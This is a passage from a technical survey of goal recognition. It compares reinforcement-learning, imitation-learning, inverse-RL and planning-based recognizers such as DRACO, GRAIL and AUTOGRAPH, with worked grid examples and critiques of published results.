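For continuous actions, the policy network outputs a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. DRACO measures how far an observed action a is from this distribution in one of two ways, and averages the result over all observations. The *Wasserstein* measure is the difference |a − ã|, where ã is an action sampled from the policy. The *Z-score* measure is the number of standard deviations between a and the mean, |a − μ| / σ. A softmin then converts the averages into probabilities for the goals, with the smallest average distance getting the highest probability.

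Suppose an arm moves at speed 0.4. The policy for goal 1 has a mean speed of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the policy for goal 2 has a mean of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the random draws land near the means, the Wasserstein distances are about 0.1 and 0.2, which favors goal 1. The Z-scores are 1.0 and 0.67, which favors goal 2. The second policy gets the lower Z-score because its standard deviation is so large that almost any speed is within one or two standard deviations of its mean. The likelihood of the observation under each curve takes the spread into account and favors goal 1 by a factor of about 2.3.

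This may be why the better measure depended on the amount of training. In the robot arm tests, Wasserstein was slightly ahead below 125,000 episodes and Z-score was ahead from 150,000, which the researchers attribute to the standard deviations taking longer to settle. Wasserstein was also better when the recognizer saw fewer than half of the actions or some actions were suboptimal.

### DRACO's results

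The tests covered 540 problems in two simulators. MiniGrid is a grid world in which the actor turns and moves forward, sometimes around lava. Panda-Gym simulates a robot arm that reaches for one of two, three or four spheres. A different learning algorithm generated the observed behavior, so it did not come from copies of the recognizer's own policies. But the observed actors were still programs trained to maximize a reward. Later work on actors with biases uses both GRAQL and DRACO as baselines.

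DRACO, GRAQL and the planner all had perfect scores in MiniGrid when at least half of the observations were visible. With 10% visible and two goals on an open grid, DRACO's F-score was 1.0, while the planner's was 0.67 because it left the two goals tied. On the lava grid, the planner scored higher than DRACO, with 0.87 against 0.60 at 10% visible and 1.0 against 0.90 at 30%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that DRACO dominates when little is visible.

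The researchers also emphasize DRACO's confidence, measured as the gap between the two highest probabilities divided by the highest. It averaged 71%, compared with 9% for GRAQL and 13% for the planner. GRAQL's figure may be low partly because its normalized Q-values make all goals look similar. But higher confidence is useful only if the recognizer is usually right. On the lava grid with 10% visible, the goal DRACO ranked first was the true one in only six problems out of ten, although its confidence was 81%, which with three goals implies an average probability of at least 72% for the goal it ranked first.

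The case for DRACO is stronger in continuous domains. The researchers had to divide the space into small cells to run GRAQL on the robot arm, and even then GRAQL barely improved when given more of the movement. DRACO did improve, and suboptimal actions in 10% or 20% of the states hardly affected it. Its networks took up 8 MB, compared with about 3,190 MB for GRAQL's tables, and trained in 13.5 minutes instead of more than 18 hours. Some of the difference in training time is because DRACO used a graphics processor and GRAQL didn't. Once trained, both recognized a goal in about 0.1 seconds, while the planner took about 2 seconds but needed no training.

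### Goals that arrive after training

Both systems must learn a policy for a goal before they can recognize it, so they have to train again whenever a goal is added. *ODGR* (Shamir, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines recognition with changing goals as a separate problem, *online dynamic goal recognition*, by specifying when each input arrives. The recognizer first receives the environment, with its states and actions, then a set of goals, then one or more observation sequences, and later another set of goals. In the paper's example, an observer watches a conference visitor on a day off. The candidate goals are first the towns of Massachusetts, then the attractions in one town, and finally the exhibits in a museum.

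A recognizer's work has three stages, which are learning the environment, adapting to the goals, and inference. A planner-based recognizer does most of its computation during inference, whereas GRAQL does most of it while adapting to the goals. GRAQL's approach is fine if the goals stay the same, but it requires a lot of computation if they keep changing.

Shamir and colleagues' own recognizer, GATLing, moves the training to the first period. It learns Q-tables for a few *base goals* and blends them when a new goal arrives:

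Q_new(s, a) = Σᵢ exp(wᵢ) Qᵢ(s, a) / Σᵢ exp(wᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the direction from s to base goal i and the direction from s to the new goal. It is 1 if the directions are the same and −1 if they are opposite.

Suppose the recognizer has tables for A, B and C, and a new goal D appears at (2,2). From (2,1), D is directly north. B and C are roughly in that direction, with a cosine of 0.83 each, and A is slightly behind, at −0.45. The tables for B and C therefore get 44% of the weight each, and the table for A gets 12%. The blended values are 65.6 for north, 62.0 for east, 60.1 for west and 56.5 for south. North correctly ranks first, although it isn't the only best move for any of the three base goals. Its true value is 100, because the move reaches D, but recognition only requires the moves to be ranked roughly correctly. GATLing also widens the lead of the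 best action in each state to correct small errors in the blend.

On an empty 8-by-8 grid, GATLing's average F-score was 0.95, compared with 0.98 for GRAQL with fully trained tables. GATLing took 1.56 seconds to prepare for a new goal, while GRAQL took 485. On a grid with two walls, GATLing scored 0.96 and GRAQL 0.93, but that test had only two candidate goals. Shamir and colleagues expect the blending to fail where Q-values change abruptly. Direction is a good guide to similarity on an open grid, but a goal behind a wall can be close in a straight line and a long way by the shortest path. It's also unclear what the "direction" of a goal would be in a domain like cooking.

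### One policy for all goals

A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), avoids blending by taking the goal as an input. A single network can therefore predict what an actor at (2,1) would do if it wanted to reach A and what it would do if it wanted to reach D. During training, the learner gets a different random goal in each episode. If it fails to reach the goal, it can still learn from the attempt through *hindsight experience replay*, which treats the place where it ended up as the goal.

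Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, used this approach in a four-room maze where a ball can roll to any point. They also proposed a broader problem in which both the environment and the goals can change from one task to the next. The recognizer starts with a prior over environments and uses what it has learned in later tasks. Their implementation uses only one maze. As the next step towards handling several, they name transfer learning and *meta-learning*, which trains a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster.

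Their goal-conditioned policy became nearly optimal for every point in the maze after about 2 million training updates. They also trained a policy for a single goal in the far corner in two separate runs. One run succeeded after 200,000 to 300,000 updates, and the other still hadn't after 2 million. Going by the successful run, training the shared policy takes fewer updates than training a separate policy for each goal once there are more than about seven to ten goals. The experiment measured only how well the policies reach their goals. It didn't test recognition, which also requires policies that differ enough from goal to goal.

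### Comparing behavior with behavior

*GRAML* (Shamir and Mirsky, 2025) trains a network to turn an observation sequence into a list of numbers, or *embedding*, rather than comparing the observations with a policy. Through *metric learning*, the network learns to place the embeddings of two sequences close together if they lead to the same goal and far apart if they don't. The paper reports that a single example sequence is enough to add a new goal.

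Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025) describe GRAML's steps in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*. GRAML picks prototype goals, trains a policy for each by reinforcement learning, and uses the policies to generate many sequences. It then trains the network on pairs of sequences, labeled 1 if they lead to the same goal and 0 if they don't. When a new goal arrives, GRAML stores the embedding of an example sequence for that goal. To recognize a goal, it embeds the observations and picks the goal whose stored embedding is closest. The designer can also include clumsy or noisy sequences in the training data so that the network learns to recognize them.

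Reinforcement learning only produces training data here, and the new goal doesn't need a reward or a policy. But an example shows only one way of reaching the goal. There are 70 shortest routes from (0,0) to C, and a walk that goes north first looks nothing like an example that goes east first. The network has to have learned from the prototype goals that two such walks can have the same goal.

### How they compare on shared tests

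In the same paper, Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues released a benchmark that runs several of these recognizers in the same environments. It includes GC-DRACO, a version of DRACO with one goal-conditioned policy, and GC-AURA, which implements Elhadad and Mirsky's approach and can fine-tune the policy for difficult goals. It also includes two versions of GRAML. BG-GRAML needs an example for each new goal, either supplied from outside or generated by a planner, while GC-GRAML generates its own examples with a goal-conditioned policy.

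Each test introduces three to nine new goals. The table shows the share of problems in which the recognizer identified the true goal when given the first 30% of the movement and when given all of it.

| Recognizer | Robot arm | Parking | Four rooms | Maze with obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | 0.90 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.56 / 0.87 | 0.57 / 0.87 |
| GC-DRACO | 0.86 / 0.98 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 |
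| GC-AURA | 0.87 / 0.98 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.25 / 0.25 |
| BG-GRAML | 0.79 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.80 |
| GC-GRAML | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.68 / 0.97 | 0.36 / 0.60 |

With the robot arm, GC-DRACO almost matches DRACO without training anything for the new goals. But in the other three environments, GC-DRACO and GC-AURA do much worse, and their scores don't change at all when they are given more of the movement. The score of 0.22 in the four rooms is about what guessing among five goals would give. Both recognizers probably gave the same answers whatever the actor did, although the paper doesn't discuss this.

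Insufficient training is one possible cause, since the benchmark's goal-conditioned policies were trained for 1 million steps and Elhadad and Mirsky's policy needed about twice as many updates in a similar maze. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GC-GRAML also relies on a goal-conditioned policy and reached 0.97 in the four rooms. A policy may generate recognizable examples and still be a poor standard for judging individual actions.

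### What a new goal costs

The recognizers need different things before they can consider a new goal:

| Recognizer | What someone must supply | Extra work for each new goal |
|---|---|---|
| GRAQL | The goal state | Train a new Q-table |
| DRACO | The goal's coordinates, for the reward | Train two new networks |
| GATLing | The goal's coordinates | Blend the existing tables |
| GC-DRACO, GC-AURA | The goal, in the form used in training | None, or some fine-tuning |
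| BG-GRAML | An example sequence, or a planner to generate one | Embed the example |
| GC-GRAML | The goal, in the form used in training | Generate and embed examples |

When each goal has its own policy, training time grows in proportion to the number of goals. At GRAQL's 485 seconds per goal, 1,000 goals would take more than five days, while GATLing would need 26 minutes on top of its initial training. The benchmark trained each single-goal policy for 300,000 steps and its goal-conditioned policy for 1 million, so the goal-conditioned policy took fewer steps than four single-goal policies. Memory use also grows in proportion to the number of goals, and GRAQL took an average of 3.4 minutes to load one of its larger tables.

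Recognition stays fast because it no longer involves planning or training. Shamir and colleagues report that a sample run of GC-GRAML in the parking environment took 12 seconds to adapt to the new goals and 0.02 seconds per recognition. These recognizers can only choose among the candidate goals they are given, and they must compare the observations with each one, so the computation still increases with the number of candidates.

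Most of these recognizers also need the goal to be a place or configuration written as coordinates. An actor that avoids the upper rows of the grid has no such goal. One could write a reward for that aim and train a separate policy, as GRAQL and DRACO do for destinations, but a policy conditioned on destinations cannot take this aim as input. BG-GRAML could accept a recording of the actor pacing along the bottom row as an example. It is unclear whether a network trained on walks to destinations would group such recordings correctly, and the benchmark has no goals of this kind.

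## Recognizers that learn from demonstrations how an agent pursues each goal

GRAQL and DRACO learn how an actor would pursue each goal if it had the reward the designer wrote. Real actors also have habits and preferences the designer doesn't know about. *GRAIL* gives the example of a person who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. The person can reach the store equally fast by going north first or east first, but nearly always goes north first, through a park. If the person sets off east, a recognizer that only considers efficiency can't tell which destination they're heading for, while someone who knows about the habit would guess the workplace.

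Here is a version of the example on the grid, with home H at (0,2), the park P at (0,3), the store G at (4,4) and the workplace W at (4,0):

```
4   .  .  .  .  G
3   P  .  .  .  .
2   H  .  .  .  .
1   .  .  .  .  .
0   .  .  .  .  W
    0  1  2  3  4
```

Each destination has 15 shortest routes, and the walker uses no others. On 30 earlier trips to the store, it went through the park 27 times and started east 3 times. On 30 trips to work, it started east 20 times and south 10 times. Now it takes a step east. The two destinations are mirror images, so a recognizer that assumes only that the walker takes a shortest route gives each a probability of 0.5. But the walker started east on 10% of its trips to the store and 67% of its trips to work. With equal priors, the probability of work is therefore 0.87.

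A recognizer can keep its list of goals and still use records like these to learn either a reward function that explains the walker's choices or a policy that copies them.

### Learning the actor's costs first

The older approach uses IRL to learn what the actor cares about on the way, then ranks the destinations with Bayes' rule. Maximum-entropy IRL is convenient for this because it assigns a probability to every route. Let Z(s → G) be the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from s to G. If the actor started at s₁ and is now at sₜ, then

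P(G | O) ∝ P(G) Z(sₜ → G) / Z(s₁ → G)

The reward collected so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. Masters and Sardina's simplified method for navigation also compares the remaining journey with the whole journey, but it uses only the optimal route for each.

On the grid, IRL fits a park weight of 2.89 to match an average of 0.9 park visits per trip to the store. This weight makes a route through the park e^2.89 = 18 times as likely as one that avoids it. Five of the 15 routes to the store go through the park, so Z from home is 5 × 18 + 10 = 100. After the step east, only the ten other routes remain, so the ratio for the store is 10/100 = 0.1. The ratio for work is 10/15, and the posterior of work is again 0.87.

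The 2008 taxi model by Ziebart and colleagues could infer a driver's destination from part of a trip. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues, 2009) applied the idea to people walking near a robot. Its model learns the cost of walking through a place from the features of that place. The robot uses the predictions to balance its travel time against disturbing people. Because the costs depend on features and not on particular locations, the model can also make predictions in a changed or different environment.

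Zeng, Xu and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Human Behavior Modeling for Goal Recognition*, applied this approach to network interdiction, in which a defender blocks parts of a network to stop an opponent from getting through. According to *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, they used IRL to learn the actor's rewards and then ran an MDP-based goal recognizer.

### Training for the goal instead of the route

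Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the weights that make the demonstrated routes most likely, but a goal recognizer needs to assign a high probability to the right goal. Gaurav and Ziebart (2019) point out that Bayes' rule gives the right posterior if the route probabilities are right, but can magnify errors in probabilities estimated from little data. In *Discriminatively Learning Inverse Optimal Control Models for Predicting Human Intentions*, they therefore train the same model to maximize P(G | O) directly.

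For each goal G, let d_G be the change in the expected feature counts after seeing the start of the trip:

d_G = (features so far + expected features from sₜ to G) − expected features from s₁ to G

If the true goal is G*, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the reward weights is

d_G* − Σ_G P(G | O) d_G

The second term is new. It compares the true goal with the average over all goals, so an error that is the same for every goal does not affect the weights.

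Suppose training starts with a park weight of 0, and the first demonstration is a trip to work that begins with a step east. No shortest route to work goes through the park, so ordinary maximum-entropy IRL learns nothing about the park from this trip. Training for the goal raises the park weight, because the step east reduces the expected number of park visits on a trip to the store from 0.33 to 0. This makes d −0.33 for the store and 0 for work. Both goals have a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is 0 − 0.5 × (−0.33) = 0.17. A higher park weight makes a step east less likely on a trip to the store, which helps to identify trips to work.

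With all 60 trips, both kinds of training give 2.89, because the model can describe this walker exactly. When the model can't do that, the results differ, because training for the goal gives up some accuracy about the route to separate the goals better. The new objective can also have several local maxima. Gaurav and Ziebart suggest starting from the weights that ordinary training finds, so that the result is at least as good as those weights on the training data.

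They tested the method on two datasets. In one, 18 people moved their own arms to steer a robot's arm towards balls hanging from the ceiling. The balls had been in different positions during training, so the model had to apply its learned costs to new goals. The other dataset consists of depth-camera videos of everyday activities, such as making cereal, with the end point of each movement as its goal. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions after the model had seen different fractions of the movement.

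| Dataset | Trained to predict | 20% seen | 40% seen | 60% seen | 80% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing | Route | 28.6 | 28.6 | 64.3 | 100 |
| Pointing | Goal | 28.6 | 35.7 | 92.8 | 100 |
| Activities | Route | 80.9 | 82.5 | 84.1 | 90.4 |
| Activities | Goal | 81.8 | 86.4 | 90.1 | 100 |

The jump from 64% to 93% is impressive, but it may rest on very few cases. The dataset contains 1,080 reaches, but every pointing result in the table is a multiple of one fourteenth, to within rounding, as they would be if only 14 reaches were tested. On the activities data, recall averaged over the classes was lower with the new training until at least 60% of the movement was visible. With 40% visible, the new training lowered it from 91% to 81%. The new training therefore probably raised overall accuracy by doing better on common classes and worse on rarer ones.

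### GRAIL: a copied policy for each goal

The name GRAIL stands for Goal Recognition Alignment through Imitation Learning. *Imitation learning* means learning a policy from demonstrations, with or without inferring a reward. GRAIL takes a separate set of demonstrations for each candidate goal and learns one policy from each set. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, who designed it, tried three ways of doing this:

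- *Behavioral cloning* (BC) treats the demonstrations as ordinary training examples, with the state as the input and the action as the correct answer. It picks the policy that makes the demonstrated actions most likely, and it doesn't need a simulator.
- *Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) trains a policy together with a second network, the discriminator. The policy acts in a simulator, and the discriminator learns to distinguish its states and actions from the demonstrated ones. The policy is rewarded when the discriminator can't, which pushes it to visit the same states and take the same actions as often as the actor did.
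- *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL) also trains a policy against a discriminator, but it recovers a reward function as well. GRAIL uses only the policy and ignores the reward.

To recognize a goal, GRAIL compares each observed action aₜ with the action that the goal's policy predicts in the same state:

score(g) = −(1/T) Σₜ ‖π_g(sₜ) − aₜ‖²

The sum runs over the T observed actions, and GRAIL picks the goal with the highest score. For discrete actions, one can treat π_g(sₜ) as a list of action probabilities and aₜ as a list with a 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. On the grid, the copied policy for the store gives north a probability of 0.9 and east 0.1. After a step east, its score is −(0.9² + 0.9²) = −1.62. The policy for work gives east 0.67 and south 0.33, for a score of −0.22, so GRAIL picks work.

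These scores rank the goals but aren't probabilities, and *GRAIL* leaves calibrated probabilities to future work. Squared error can also be misleading when the actor has two ways of doing the same thing. If a robot arm passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a policy that outputs a single average action predicts a movement straight ahead. Both of the actor's usual movements score badly, even for the right goal.

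### Results by condition

The experiments compared GRAIL with GRAQL on a 9-by-9 grid and with DRACO on a simulated robot arm. On the grid, GRAIL learned from seven demonstrations per goal and was tested on three others. For the arm, it learned from 150 and was tested on 50.

The *biased* condition recreates the park example with two goals. The actor always reaches one goal by going north and then east, and the other by going east and then south. With 20% to 40% of the walk visible, all three versions of GRAIL had a perfect F-score, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. But the test was easy for any method trained on the demonstrations, because the test walks followed the same preferred routes as the training walks. The actor also started facing east, so its first action, either a turn or a step forward, was enough to distinguish the two goals.

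In the *suboptimal* condition on the grid, the actor makes extra turns on the spot before each action but doesn't change its route. The table shows average F-scores over ten runs for this condition and for optimal behavior.

| Behavior | Goals | Visible | GRAQL | BC | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Optimal | 2 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
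| Optimal | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Optimal | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Suboptimal | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Suboptimal | 2 | 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Suboptimal | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

When the actor was optimal and there were two or four goals, GRAQL had the best average at every level of visibility. It also beat behavioral cloning in all nine optimal conditions, including those with six goals. This is expected, since GRAQL's assumption about the actor was true and seven demonstrations are not many to learn from. GRAIL's advantage is clearest with six goals and a suboptimal actor.

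Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The full version of *GRAIL* reports overlapping 95% confidence intervals for GRAQL (0.55 to 1.00) and behavioral cloning (0.57 to 0.93) with two goals, a suboptimal actor and 10% visibility. With six goals and 30% visibility, GRAQL's interval (0.38 to 0.76) lies just below GAIL's (0.77 to 0.82).

In the *noisy* condition, the researchers added random errors to the arm's movements and showed the recognizers only the first 2% of each. Behavioral cloning did best at every noise level, and GAIL did better relative to the others as the noise increased. DRACO and AIRL did worse. According to the results section, all three versions of GRAIL outperformed DRACO without noise, although the paper's introduction describes them as equal to it or slightly worse.

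Neither GRAQL nor DRACO learned from the demonstrations, so these experiments mostly show that knowing an actor's habits helps. They don't show that copying a policy is better than learning a reward from the same data, because they didn't test any of the older recognizers that learn a reward.

GRAIL also took less time to train. On the grid, behavioral cloning took about 5 seconds per goal, GAIL 60 and AIRL 240, compared with about 300 for GRAQL. On the arm, all three took less than half as long as DRACO, although DRACO's models needed the least storage.

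### Are the actor's rewards redundant?

*Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* mentions Zeng and colleagues' work and argues that learning the actor's rewards is "redundant" for goal recognition. It says that GRAQL skips this step and learns from the actor's past experience of pursuing specific goals. But GRAQL learns only from its own attempts in a simulator, so it cannot find out about the park.

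The park example supports part of the argument, because behavioral cloning identifies the trip to work without inferring a reward. A recognizer with a policy that predicts the actor well doesn't also need an explanation of why the actor behaves that way. But it does need the information about the actor's preferences that a reward function would contain, and the designer's reward of 100 for reaching the store leaves this out.

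The case for learning rewards is stronger when the environment changes. Suppose the city closes the park at (0,3) and opens a new one at (0,1), just south of the walker's home, and the walker again steps east. A recognizer that has learned a weight of 2.89 for parks can recompute the routes. The new routes give a 90% chance that someone going to work would go south through the new park, while 10 of the 15 routes to the store start east. The posterior probability of work therefore falls from 0.87 to 0.13.

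The copied policies haven't changed, so GRAIL would still pick work. A recognizer that assumes only that the walker is efficient would still give each destination a probability of 0.5. If the walker does like parks, the old demonstrations are now worse than none, because they favor the wrong answer.

The reward is useful here only if IRL has inferred the right reason for the old behavior. The walker's earlier trips could reflect a liking for the park, a liking for the street it was on, or habit. If the reason was habit, the copied policies are right and the recomputed routes are wrong. Only trips in other environments could show which explanation is right, which is why IRL needs several environments to identify a reward.

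*GRAIL* acknowledges that its experiments assume fixed environment dynamics and don't test transfer to new environments. Its AIRL version recovers a reward that might help with transfer, but the recognizer doesn't use it. Gaurav and Ziebart's pointing experiment provides some evidence for transfer, since the balls that served as goals had moved between training and testing. However, nothing else had changed, and the space around the robot contained no obstacles.

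### Labeled demonstrations for every goal

GRAIL needs recordings of the actor pursuing each candidate goal, and someone has to know the goal of each one. The goal is easy to tell when the actor is walking somewhere, because the destination is clear at the end of the trip. It's harder to tell when the actor gives up halfway, or when two goals end in the same place.

Each new goal also needs its own recordings and its own policy. If a café opens at (4,2), GRAIL can't include it as a possible goal until it has trained on several recordings of the walker going there. IRL with a shared park weight needs only the café's location, because it applies what it learned from trips to other places. Zhang and colleagues' cooking domain has more than 1,000 possible meals, so at seven recordings per goal, GRAIL would need over 7,000 labeled recordings.

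The recordings should also come from the actor the recognizer will observe, or from someone with similar habits. In GRAIL's experiments, the same procedure generated the training and test behavior. If the recordings came from many people, the policy for the store would reflect their average habits and might miss this walker's preference for the park. Recording one person this closely raises privacy concerns. *GRAIL* warns that such systems could be used for surveillance and recommends collecting and keeping as little sensitive behavioral data as possible.

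## Deriving candidate goals from the domain model

In most goal recognition experiments, a person writes a short list of candidate goals. Ramírez and Geffner's test domains averaged between 2 and 20 goals per problem, and GRAQL's problems each had four similar goals. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) describes the ideal answer as a set containing only the correct goal, and assumes that this goal is on the list.

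Such a test measures how well a recognizer separates the listed goals, so the result depends heavily on what else is on the list. Take the two moves east from (0,0) to (2,0) and the 2010 cost-difference formula, with β = 1 and equal priors:

| Candidate goals | Posterior of A |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 |
| A, B and C | 0.63 |
| All 25 cells | 0.09 |

The actor's behavior and the formula are the same in every row. With all 25 cells as candidates, A ties with (2,0) and (3,0), because the actor might be about to stop. Whoever wrote the list of three destinations had already ruled that out. Choosing similar candidate goals makes a test harder, but the test still doesn't show whether the recognizer could find the right goal without being given it.

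### Goals with blanks in them

A *goal schema* is a goal with blanks, so writing one schema can produce many goals. "Find a file named ___" becomes a separate goal for every possible name. Lesh and Etzioni (1995), in *A Sound and Fast Goal Recognizer*, used 249 schemas to recognize what people were trying to do with Unix commands. Their recognizer also needs a description of each command's preconditions and effects, but it doesn't need a plan library or the initial state.

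Lesh and Etzioni's recognizer starts with all the goals and discards those that don't fit the observed actions. It assumes that the actor may be inefficient but never does anything irrelevant, so every action must contribute to the goal or to another action in the plan. The recognizer builds a graph with a link wherever one action could support another action or a goal. It then deletes impossible links, such as one from a future action to a past one. If no path leads from an observed action to a goal, it discards the goal. For example, if someone changes to the directory "papers", the recognizer discards the goal of finding a free printer. As long as the assumptions hold, it never discards the true goal.

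But many wrong goals survive as well. Lesh and Etzioni gave students tasks in plain English and recorded their commands. Hong (2001) later tested a different method on the same data in *Goal Recognition through Goal Graph Analysis*. The table shows how many goals were left after the last command.

| Task | Lesh and Etzioni | Hong |
|---|---|---|
| Find a file named "core" | 155 | 4 |
| Find a ".tex" file containing "motivating" | 37 | 1 |
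| Find a machine with a low load, and check whether a certain person is logged in to another | 1 | 2 |
| Compress all large files in a directory tree | 15 | 1 |

The first task left 155 goals because the students only changed directories and listed files, which they might do for almost any file search. The last task left 15 goals, the true goal alone and combined with each of 14 others, because nothing the students did ruled out that they also wanted, say, a free printer. Lesh and Etzioni conclude that a Unix user's actions are unlikely to single out one goal, even from a fairly small list. The remaining goals can still be informative. In the "motivating" task, all 37 remaining goals involved finding a file that contains some word, and the recognizer had narrowed the list to these an average of 12 commands before the students finished.

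Hong's recognizer leaves fewer goals because it keeps only those the actor has at least partly achieved. It builds a *goal graph*, which records the facts true after each action and the goals these facts satisfy. The graph links two actions if an effect of the earlier one satisfies a precondition of the later one. A goal remains a candidate if these links connect it to most of the observed actions (more than two thirds in the experiments). The recognizer then drops goals that another goal makes redundant and keeps those that account for the most actions. It can therefore tolerate a few irrelevant commands. It requires the initial state as well as the goal schemas and action descriptions.

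The true goal was among the remaining goals in 13 of 14 tasks, and in seven it was the only one left. The recognizer failed when a student looked for a printer that was out of paper, because the student's commands didn't achieve the goal. Hong counts as a success a task in which the user had to find a file with fewer than 20 words. The recognizer returned the goal of finding the file "index.tex" with its word count and extension, since no command showed the user comparing the count with 20. The method explains behavior after it occurs and can't predict a goal the actor has not yet begun to achieve.

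Hong also tested the method on about 10,000 to 100,000 possible goals, and the processing time grew roughly in proportion to their number. He created the extra goals by changing the files and directories while keeping the same 249 schemas, so the larger sets covered many more files but no new kinds of goals.

### Counting the combinations

A STRIPS goal is a set of facts, so a recognizer could do without schemas and treat any combination of facts in the domain model as a possible goal. Even a small model with 100 facts would then have 166,750 possible goals of up to three facts (100 single facts, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples).

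At two planner calls per goal, 166,750 candidate goals would require 333,500 calls. The optimal planner in Ramírez and Geffner's logistics tests took 121 seconds for ten goals. At that rate, the full set would take 23 days, and the recognizer would have to start again after each new observation. Even the greedy planner, at 4 seconds for ten goals, would take more than 18 hours.

Many combinations are impossible, but removing them still leaves too many goals. Suppose the 100 facts describe ten packages, each of which can be in one of ten places. No package can be in two places at once, which leaves 124,600 goals of up to three facts. If a goal can mention any number of packages, there are about 26 billion.

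### How AUTOGRAPH builds a goal

In *Domain Independent Goal Recognition*, Pattison and Long (2010) avoid this by storing one probability for each fact. They assume that the facts in a goal are independent, so their recognizer, AUTOGRAPH, takes the probability of a combination to be proportional to the product of the probabilities of its facts. It stores 100 numbers for the ten packages. It needs the domain model, the initial state and a complete record of the actor's actions.

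Before the actor moves, AUTOGRAPH sets the initial probabilities by looking at the role each fact plays in the model:

- Facts that actions can make true but that no action requires, such as a letter having been mailed, get a high probability.
- Facts that objects usually pass through on the way to something else get a low one. A package inside a truck is an example, since the actor probably wants it delivered.
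- Facts that the actor could achieve with one action from the start get almost none.
- Facts that no action can change get a probability of zero.

Pattison and Long call the exact values "somewhat arbitrary", although their first experiments suggested that the choice made little difference. They justify the single-action rule by arguing that a problem solvable in one step would hardly count as a planning problem. This is reasonable for planning benchmarks, but people often have goals that take one step to achieve, such as having a window open.

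After each action, a planning heuristic estimates how many more actions the actor would need to achieve each fact. A heuristic doesn't search for a complete plan, so it is much faster than a planner. If a fact has become closer, AUTOGRAPH raises its probability. If the fact has become more distant, AUTOGRAPH sets its probability to zero, and if the distance hasn't changed, it leaves the probability unchanged. The exception involves *landmarks*, which are facts that every plan for some other fact must make true along the way. When the actor approaches a landmark, AUTOGRAPH also somewhat raises the probability of the facts that require it.

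To assemble a goal, AUTOGRAPH groups facts that exclude one another, such as the possible locations of one package. It takes the most probable fact from each group if its probability is above a threshold, and breaks ties at random. It leaves out any fact incompatible with one already selected. The result is a single guess, such as "package 1 at the airport and package 4 at the depot". Once the actor has finished, AUTOGRAPH uses only facts that are true in the final state.

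### Where independence fails

The independence assumption causes errors when the actor has to move away from one part of its goal to achieve another. Suppose a truck at (0,0) carries parcel 1 for A at (4,0) and parcel 2 for B at (0,4). The shortest route that visits both takes 12 moves. If the truck drives one cell east, only 11 moves remain, so it has made progress towards the combined goal. But the distance to B has increased from 4 to 5, so AUTOGRAPH sets the probability of "parcel 2 at B" to zero.

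It also fails when the actor wants facts only in certain combinations. Suppose someone wants a printer and its cable in the same office, which is equally likely to be office X or office Y. Each of the four facts has a probability of 0.5, so multiplying them gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Two of these combinations put the printer and the cable in different offices, which the person would never want. The error shrinks as the person carries both items towards X, because the probabilities of the printer being wanted there and the cable being wanted there both rise. Pattison and Long acknowledge that their assumption is poor for strongly correlated goals and mention stacking blocks as a domain where it doesn't hold.

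### AUTOGRAPH's results

Pattison and Long tested AUTOGRAPH on five domains from planning competitions, using the best-known solutions as the observed behavior. Precision is the share of facts in the guessed goal that belong to the true goal, and recall is the share of the true goal's facts that appear in the guessed goal. The table shows precision / recall at four points in the plan for one of the three heuristics they tried.

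| Plan seen | Depots | Driverlog | Rovers | Zenotravel | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.43 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.29 | 0.81 / 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.26 | 0.29 / 0.49 |
| 75% | 0.34 / 0.50 | 0.72 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.66 | 0.61 / 0.48 | 0.27 / 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.91 |

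Halfway through a plan, AUTOGRAPH identified only a third of the goal's facts on average, and more than half of the facts it predicted were wrong. These scores cannot be compared with those of a recognizer that picks one of four complete goals, because AUTOGRAPH has to construct the goal itself.

At the end of a plan, a recognizer could achieve perfect recall by returning every fact in the final state, so precision is more informative. Precision was low in Depots and Storage. In Depots, the trucks stop once they have delivered the last package, so AUTOGRAPH wrongly includes their final locations in the goal.

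Pattison and Long also tried combining the final state with the initial probabilities, ignoring all updates from the observed actions. Precision rose in four of the five domains, by about 41% in Depots and 50% in Storage, and fell slightly in Driverlog. So at the end of a plan, AUTOGRAPH's initial assumptions about what goals usually look like were often more useful than its updates from the observed actions.

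### Bayesian updates and imperfect actors

Pattison and Long (2011), in *Accurately Determining Intermediate and Terminal Plan States Using Bayesian Goal Recognition*, replaced the rule that sets probabilities to zero with Bayes' rule. The likelihood of an action O if fact f is a goal is

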